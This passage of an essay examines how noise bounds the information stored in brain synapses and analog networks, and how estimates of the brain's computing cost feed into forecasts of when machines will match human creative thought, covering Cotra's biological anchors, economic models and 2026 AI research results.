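For *p* = 0.1 and CV = 0.083, this is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. For *p* = 0.5, it is 145 spikes, or under two and a half minutes. A program that copied this kind of learning might need more bits to store the running average than to store the synapse's size. If each spike shifts the average by about one part in 1,300, the program needs around 11 bits to register the change.

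In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed spines from the same block without the 69% criterion. They sorted 288 spines into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair, which gave 24 sizes. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse's size would hold log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits. Allowing for how common each size actually was, they got 4.1 bits. They estimated the bin width from only ten pairs, so the number of sizes has a standard error of more than five.

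*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports lower figures of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammalian brains, equivalent to 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. The paper attributes its lower result for the rat hippocampus to its different method of estimating information.

All these estimates fit in one byte, which has 256 levels. Bartol and colleagues treat 4.7 bits as a minimum, and size may not capture everything about a synapse, such as how its response changes during a burst. But one byte could hold a scale almost ten times finer than theirs.

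A program must also record which neuron each synapse contacts, and this may take more memory than the strengths. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits. For 10^14 synapses, full addresses would need about 460 terabytes and 5-bit strengths about 60, although connections between nearby cells could use shorter addresses.

We can't multiply bits per synapse by the number of synapses to find how much a person can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states measures how much an ideal observer could read from it, but a brain has to retrieve the information through spikes. Different synapses may also store overlapping information. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) develops formulas for the information that single connections,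 pairs and larger groups hold in a model memory network, but these don't yet replace measurements of real tissue.

### What noise does to analog networks

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that noise in the activity of a network like Siegelmann's removes its extra power, even if the weights are exact.

Maass and Orponen consider machines that read a sequence of symbols and decide whether it belongs to a given set, such as all sequences with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. A Turing machine can do this for a sequence of any length because it has as much tape as it needs for counting. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, so it can't keep an exact count if the sequence is long enough. They prove that an analog network with any amount of noise, however small, can recognise only sets that some finite automaton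 can recognise, even if the network has unlimited time.

Roughly, the reason is that noise soon erases the difference between two states that are very close together, so a limited range contains only finitely many usefully different states. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network has a fixed size and its activity stays within limits. A person who can keep adding pages to a notebook doesn't meet this condition.
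- Noise affects the network's state at every step, and its probabilities vary smoothly instead of concentrating on a few exact values.
- The network's answers must be right more than half the time, by some fixed margin.

The second assumption matters most for brains. In 1994, Siegelmann studied a different kind of noise, in which whole units or connections occasionally fail. Maass and Orponen consider that kind of noise insufficient for analog computation, where every quantity is always slightly wrong.

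In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved a stricter limit for noise, such as Gaussian noise, that has some chance, however small, of moving the network a long way in a single step. A network with such noise cannot even recognise whether a sequence begins with 0, because the noise eventually erases the first symbol's effect. In their proof, each step reduces the difference between the effects of two histories by at least a fraction *c*, which depends on the noise. If *c* is 0.01 and the network must be right 75% of the time, only the last 69 symbols of a long sequence can affect its answer.

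People remember events for decades, so either brain noise is of another kind or *c* is extremely small. *c* could easily be small in a large system, since noise would have to disturb many parts at once to erase a memory. Computers with Gaussian noise in their circuits would face the same limit, yet they keep files for years. If noise can never push the state beyond some small distance, the limit doesn't apply. Maass and Orponen show that for any finite automaton, some analog network can do the same job without error if the bound on the noise is small enough.

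These theorems support computability, but they don't usefully limit the computing resources required. A computer with *n* bits of memory is a finite automaton with 2^*n* possible states, and *n* could be small enough for a pocket calculator or so large that the machine would be bigger than the observable universe. The evidence that a brain's state would fit in a manageable amount of memory comes from measurements, such as the number of distinguishable synapse sizes.

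Defenders of analog computation can reply that the theorems assume noise everywhere, while a brain might protect some crucial quantity from it. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz cite the logician Georg Kreisel's view that it is an open question whether any natural phenomenon leads to an uncomputable number. They also quote Stannett's speculation that biological systems are very likely more powerful than Turing machines if they really use analog or quantum computation. Neither point identifies a noise-free quantity in the brain, and any such quantity could affect behaviour only through noisy synapses and neurons.

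A more modest defence is that analog processes save work, even if they can't compute anything new. The currents from thousands of synapses add up as they flow together in a dendrite, while a digital program has to perform an addition for each one. This is an advantage, but Carlsmith's estimate already includes those additions.

### The same brain run twice

Nolte and colleagues used a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, to see how quickly noise changes what a circuit does. They saved the simulation's complete state and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could find no trace of the shared starting point.

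The circuit also amplified tiny disturbances when both runs used the same random numbers for noise. Adding one spike to one neuron still made the activity diverge, though more slowly. Even a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had a similar effect. This sensitivity to small differences is called chaos.

Chaos seems to threaten bounded cost because the longer a simulation had to follow the brain's exact path, the more precision it would need. If errors grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, for example, each extra correct digit at the start would keep the simulation on that path for only another 50 milliseconds, and staying on it for a minute would take 1,200 extra digits.

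But a brain restored to an earlier state and run again would not repeat its own path either, because different synapses would fail to transmit and the spikes would soon differ. Requiring a program to match one exact history would therefore demand more than the original brain could do. A fairer standard is whether the program produces the same range of behaviour, with the same frequencies, in the same situations.

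For example, a person asked to name a city might say Lisbon or Rome, depending on which synapses happened to release neurotransmitter. An emulation would not have to give the same answer as the original, but it would have failed if the original had lived in Lisbon and the emulation had never heard of the city.

This standard still requires a program to be precise at times, because a good simulation should be as reliable or variable as the brain is under the same conditions. When Nolte and colleagues gave their model weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, its spikes briefly became reliable to the millisecond. This may explain why Hires and colleagues found such regular responses in the cortex, even though London and colleagues found it so sensitive to disturbance.

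The program also has to reproduce how noise is correlated across neurons. If 10,000 neurons have independent noise, averaging their activity makes the noise 100 times smaller. If the noise in each pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.01, averaging makes it only about 10 times smaller. In that case, a program that gave every neuron independent noise would make the noise in the average about ten times too small, even though each neuron looked right by itself.

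A range of behaviour is harder to check than a single path. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in a thousand trials, researchers would need about 3,000 trials. People also learn from each trial, and researchers cannot reset them. An emulation might therefore match someone's everyday behaviour while its rare responses remained untested.

### Noise that does useful work

Noise may help a brain work. A signal too weak to bring a neuron to its threshold never makes it fire on its own. With some noise added, the neuron will fire occasionally, and more often when the signal is stronger, so the average activity of many such neurons can reveal the signal. Randomness may also help an animal escape a predator or try a new approach to a problem. A program that removed all the noise to save computation might therefore perform worse.

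The program can add noise, as Nolte and colleagues did. Computers usually generate pseudorandom numbers, which are calculated by a fixed rule from a starting value but pass statistical tests for randomness. If a brain needed truly random events, engineers could attach a physical source of noise to the computer.

A simple generator takes around ten operations per number. Counting each operation as one FLOP, the cost for a human brain depends on how often the program needs a new random number:

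| Where the program adds noise | Random numbers per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Each spike arriving at a synapse | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Each neuron, every millisecond | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Each synapse, every millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The first two rows are within Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, although the second alone equals his central estimate. The third is at least ten times the top of the range. A model doesn't need that much computation to include the neurotransmitter that synapses sometimes release when no spike has arrived, because it doesn't have to check every synapse each millisecond. For each synapse, the program can draw one random number to set the time until the next spontaneous release, and compute nothing more for spontaneous release there until then.

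Unreliable synapses could even reduce the total computation. If only 10% of arriving spikes release neurotransmitter, a program can first draw a random number for each spike and skip the rest of the transmission calculation for the other 90%.

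## What the answer does to dates for machines that match human creative thought

Noise lets a program store most of a brain's quantities in a byte or two each, so noise is no reason to raise estimates of the computing power needed. Those estimates still range from about 10^13 to beyond 10^21 FLOP/s. In most forecasts, this uncertainty moves the date when machines match human creative thought by much less than the many decades it might suggest.

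Creative thought here means producing new results, designs or works that experts judge original and valuable. People can test for this without settling what a machine experiences. Mathematicians can check a proof that solves a previously open problem. A second laboratory can build a design and see whether it works. Editors can rate stories without knowing which ones a machine wrote. To match people, a machine would have to succeed about as often as good professionals, across many fields and in comparable time. The judges would also need to know who chose the problem, who supplied the main idea, and how many failed attempts they weren't shown.

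### Where the brain enters a forecast

Some forecasters use the brain only to show that machines can match human creative thought. Human brains do creative work, so if a brain can be run as software at bounded cost, some program can do that work at bounded cost too. This is a reason to expect such machines eventually, but not by any particular date.

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on when a computer as fast as a brain would be affordable. Such a computer is already affordable by Carlsmith's central estimate, but we can't use that to predict when anyone will have the software.

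The brain can also help us estimate the cost of obtaining the software. Engineers now produce their most capable programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them. If we know how large a program has to be, we can try to estimate how much computation its training needs and when someone will be able to pay for it.

### Cotra's model

The most influential forecast of this last kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's study. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from matching human creative thought, but Cotra expected a transformative system to need skill at scientific research.

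Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. She multiplied it by ten because she judged that the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains. Her model therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes the model to process as much as a person does in one second.

She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Ordinary networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected a transformative one to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Carlsmith's figures helped her choose that rate, because a typical synapse receives a spike about as often. Cotra settled on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than she thought a brain has synapses. The computation needed for training is then

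training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α,

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. *K P*^α is the number of horizons' worth of data the network needs, with α around 0.8.

For a network of this size, *K P*^α is roughly 10^13. Training takes about 10^29 FLOP if one second is enough to judge a change, and about 3×10^36 FLOP if judging it takes a year, as it might for a research project. Cotra called *H*, the time needed to judge a change, her biggest source of uncertainty, and it matters far more here than any doubt about neurons within Carlsmith's range.

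She didn't rely on this formula alone. A guide to the report by the research organisation Epoch AI lists six "anchors", each a different guess about what training a brain-like system would involve:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with *H* up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons |
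| Medium horizon | The same, with *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | |
| Long horizon | The same, with *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Every anchor except evolution uses the human brain's FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor shows how much Cotra adjusted the estimates. Before adjustment, it was 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years), only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She raised the figure because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's and such a low total implied that transformative AI could almost have existed already.

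To turn FLOP into dates, she assumed that hardware prices would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance that somebody could afford the training by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

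In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because she had decided that a system able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up everything that came after. Such a system might be smaller and need shorter horizons. This reasoning had nothing to do with brains. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

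### What went wrong with the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra's framework has held up well but that her date now looks about 20 years too late. It uses figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices fairly accurately. But she expected better algorithms to add about 30% a year to what a given amount of computation could achieve, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had based the 30% estimate mostly on one study of image classifiers, and she had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

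Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. By a rough calculation, going from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor of 3×10^34 FLOP, a factor of 3×10^11, would take about 21 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster one.

The training requirement would have to be about six billion times higher to cancel out those ten years. In Cotra's formula, that means a brain that needs more than 250,000 times as much computation as she assumed. Astral Codex Ten similarly found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the forecast.

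Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion. Such agreement is weak support for a model, and nobody will know whether the anchors were right until a machine matches human creative thought.

Some critics had rejected the anchors from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected researchers to find a new method that made the comparison with brains irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits. That is a sensible way to use estimates of how much computation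 would probably be enough, because they can make a very late date less plausible but can't exclude an early one.

### The same method, with the opposite result

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used the brain as a guide to cost, and put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. By their standard of cheap labour in nearly every job, an expensive machine of superhuman ability wouldn't count. They list ten things that must all happen and multiply the probabilities, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

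| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Engineers build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
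| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Their high estimate for the brain affects the 16% directly and the 46% indirectly, since programs that need less computation would need fewer chips. If we learned that matching a brain took so little computation that both were certain, the total would rise to only about 5%. Most of the remaining doubt is about algorithms, training, robots and politics.

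Several of these conditions don't apply to creative thought. A machine that proved theorems or designed drugs would need no robot body, and it could still be worth running at $1,000 an hour. If we keep only the conditions on algorithms and running cost, their probabilities multiply to about 10%. If we drop the cost condition too, the probability is the 60% they gave to finding the algorithms. So the brain's computing cost matters a good deal to their forecast for cheap labour, but much less to whether a machine will do creative work at any price.

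Multiplying many probabilities also makes a low answer likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. They say they avoided the usual mistakes, such as ignoring other routes to the same result or failing to raise later probabilities once earlier steps have succeeded. A reader who doubts this can change the probabilities, but only large changes to several of them would raise the result above 10%.

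### How many years a costlier brain would add

Suppose that the brain needs a thousand or a million times as much computation as a forecaster assumed, and that training costs rise in proportion. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the delay is

ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years, or ln 1,000,000 / ln 5 ≈ 8.6 years.

Fivefold a year is a little faster than the fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, that *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives for the preceding decade. The delay is much longer if spending stays flat and the only improvement is that hardware prices halve every 2.5 years. It is also longer under Cotra's formula, because a larger network needs more data as well as more computation per second. With α at 0.8, a thousandfold increase in the brain's computation per second raises the computation needed for training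 about 250,000-fold.

| What grows | 1,000 times the brain cost | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times, Cotra's formula | 1,000,000 times, Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, 10.7-fold a year | 3 years | 6 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Training compute, fivefold a year | 4 years | 9 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| Hardware price-performance only | 25 years | 50 years | 45 years | 90 years |

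By the same calculation, moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would delay the date by less than six years if the compute needed for training rises in proportion and the compute available grows fivefold a year.

The short delays assume that fast growth continues, which depends mostly on money. If a training run now costs $1 billion, using a thousand times as much computation in 4.3 years would cost about $300 billion, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is roughly 1% of American GDP, the most Cotra thought anyone would spend. Using a million times as much computation in 8.6 years would cost about $92 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

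So the nine-year figure is too optimistic unless something other than spending drives the growth. After the first thousandfold increase, falling prices alone would take another 25 years to deliver the second. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, it would take about five years. But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow when spending does.

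A more basic reason for caution about all of these delays is that a higher estimate for the brain would delay only machines that need as much computation as a brain. It wouldn't make any existing program less able, so the table is most useful for abilities that no machine has yet shown.

If brains turned out not to be computable, this way of estimating a date would fail, since no finite FLOP/s would correspond to a brain. Machines might still match human creative work, either by using different methods from the brain's, as chess programs do, or because engineers built a device that used the same non-computable physics. Penrose's theory places that physics in ordinary matter, so it doesn't limit the process to living cells. Forecasters would have to judge from what machines had achieved, and could no longer be sure that a program exists for every human ability.

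### When every kind of work has a price in computation

Economists who model the arrival of AGI also rely on the premise, usually in a single equation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work ω that an economy completes as

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω) / α(ω).

*L* is the work people do, *Q* is the computation assigned to the job, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work. (This α is unrelated to Cotra's.) If a computer can't do a job, α for that job is infinite. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work. He includes physical work and assumes that enough computation can make up for the lack of a human touch.

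He also assumes that the supply of computation grows without limit. Computers then eventually take part in all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. People can still have jobs, but nobody will pay them more than a computer would cost to do the same work. Wages converge to the value of the computation that a worker saves, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

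In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income cannot exceed the human share of all computation, counting each person as the computation needed to run their brain. The date when this limit falls to one half therefore depends on how much computation a brain requires. Restrepo uses 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain and 10^21 FLOP/s for all the computers in the world today. At 10^16 FLOP/s each, eight billion people equal 8×10^25 FLOP/s, so computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold before the limit fell to one half. At the recent pace of about a thousandfold every 18 years, this would take 29 years. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, it would take 41 years.

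In this economy, workers do better if their abilities take a lot of computation to reproduce. But α is the computation needed by the most efficient program that does the job, which may be less than a copied brain would need, so brain estimates can only suggest a ceiling for wages. If a program can write a good contract with a millionth of a brain's computation, that smaller amount sets a lawyer's pay for the task.

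Creative work falls on both sides of his distinction. He lists advancing science as a likely bottleneck, and literature, design and crafts as work that an economy could leave to people while it kept growing. If scientific creativity were non-computable, his main results would no longer follow, because growth would depend on a supply of scientists that computers couldn't increase. Growth would be affected much less if writing poetry were non-computable.

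Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. They rank small tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In one version of the model, there is a most difficult task, an assumption they justify by citing Carlsmith on the brain's finite capacity. The threshold passes that task after a finite time, machines can then do everything, and wages collapse. In the other, there are always harder tasks. Wages can grow forever if enough tasks remain above the threshold as it rises, but if too few remain, wages eventually collapse even though people still have some tasks left.

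The premise limits the computation per second of brain activity, but a difficult project can occupy many people for decades, so the premise doesn't quite establish that there is a hardest task. Still, Korinek and Suh break such projects into small steps, each of which a single brain can do, so a limit for each step is plausible.

A very distant limit could also look like no limit for a long time. If the hardest tasks needed a million times as much computation as expected, and the threshold rose fourfold a year, there would still be some work that only people could do for another ten years. The dates in the paper's scenarios don't depend on a brain estimate. Full automation takes 5 years in one scenario and 20 in another because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave that range in 2023.

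Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's both assume that every human task has a finite cost, but average wages end up higher than before AGI in Restrepo's and collapse in Korinek and Suh's. Knowing that the assumption is true would therefore not be enough to predict what happens to wages.

### Deutsch and the missing idea

David Deutsch, who proposed one of the physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis, argues in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that the universality of computation guarantees that some program can do whatever a brain does, given enough time and memory. But he rejects the dates that people derive from this, because engineers don't yet understand creativity, by which he means the ability to produce new explanations. He thinks this is mainly a philosophical problem. He compares hoping that creativity will appear in larger machines without a theory of it to expecting skyscrapers to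 fly if we build them tall enough.

If he is right, measuring the brain's computation more accurately would not help us predict when machines will be creative. One good idea might make creative machines possible on hardware we already have, but that idea might not come for a century. Carlsmith allows for this too when he warns that the right software may be very hard to write.

The main objection to Deutsch is that evolution produced creative human brains by trial and error, without a theory of creativity. Training a neural network is also a search, and it can find programs that its designers don't understand. Engineers have used it to build networks that produce fluent language and working computer code without first explaining how people produce either. Deutsch could reply that these abilities don't require creating new explanations. We can now examine what machines produce to see whether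 it includes any.

### What machines produced in 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest results because proofs can be checked. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and then solved the one problem in it that no AI had solved. This is very strong evidence of mathematical skill, but the people who set the problems already had the answers, so solving them didn't add to mathematics.

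On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, the company had claimed that the same model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that the new results include one about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, has no zeros. Another is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of shapes.

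Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Errors in the reasoning of those proofs are very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements mean what the manuscripts claim. OpenAI says the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain mistakes. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is original or valuable, and mathematicians have had almost no time to judge that. If even a few of the major results survive review and experts consider the methods new, machines will have met the definition of creative thought in one field.

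It is harder to say who had the idea in a scientific case from September. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what Claude contributed. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude may have been a useful collaborator without having made the creative step. To find out, someone would need a record of what the scientists knew and what they told Claude.

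In a more controlled test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way.

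Since the questions came from unpublished work, the agents couldn't have copied the answers. But there were only two cases, and the judges had spent months on their own solutions, which may have made them hard to please. Stronger models have also appeared since. The result suggests that machines can carry out research more easily than they can judge what would make it good, and creative thought requires that judgment most.

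Psychologists' tests show something similar at a much simpler level. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people at listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. The best models scored higher than the average person but lower than the more creative people. The models were from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, so newer ones might do better. But a list of unrelated words isn't a new result that experts value, and a high score is weak evidence that a person or model could write a good novel or devise an important experiment.

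Together these cases make it much harder to argue that machines can't produce anything original, at least in mathematics. They don't yet show that machines can match people across fields, particularly where nobody can check an answer quickly. None of them depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because a machine that succeeds is a direct test of how much computation the work takes.

### Why current forecasts say little about brains

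Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute a future system will require, but it bases its estimate on the past performance of AI systems. The original version of its model predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This version starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

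A simple extrapolation with this method can give dates as early as 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate in their group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months of work, say 120 to 500 hours. At that doubling rate, the horizon would reach those lengths between spring and the end of 2027.

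This is an illustration, not the group's forecast. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The results of those tasks can also be scored, unlike most creative work, and a system that succeeds half the time may not be useful.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets a stricter standard, 80% reliability on tasks that take a month. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, it puts that four years away, in 2029. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which would shorten the wait to about three years. The choice of doubling time thus moves the date by about a year, and the calculation uses no estimate of the brain's computation.

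*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports judgements that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047. Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, slightly lower than the 47% that Cotra's original model gave for a different event.

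Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would include novelists, mathematicians and architects. That standard is closer to matching human creative thought than automating a company's programmers is, and it explains some of the gap between the panel's dates and those based on time horizons. But the institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

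Forecasters have good reasons to prefer machine trends and judgement to brain estimates. Anyone can test a new model within days of its release, while the amount of computing needed to match the brain remains uncertain by many orders of magnitude after decades of work. Machines have also become good enough that their record is a better guide to the next few years than a comparison with neurons. But forecasters can learn little from trends about abilities nobody has measured, such as choosing a research question that will matter in ten years.

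The dates still differ by about 20 years, from around 2030 in Davidson's model with Crox's corrections to 2050 for the median expert. If computing grows fivefold a year, a gap that large would require raising the estimate of the computation a brain needs by a factor of about 10^14, assuming the computation needed for training rose in proportion. Much of the disagreement is instead about what counts as success, whether growth in computing will continue, and whether skill at tasks with quick, checkable answers will extend to work without them.
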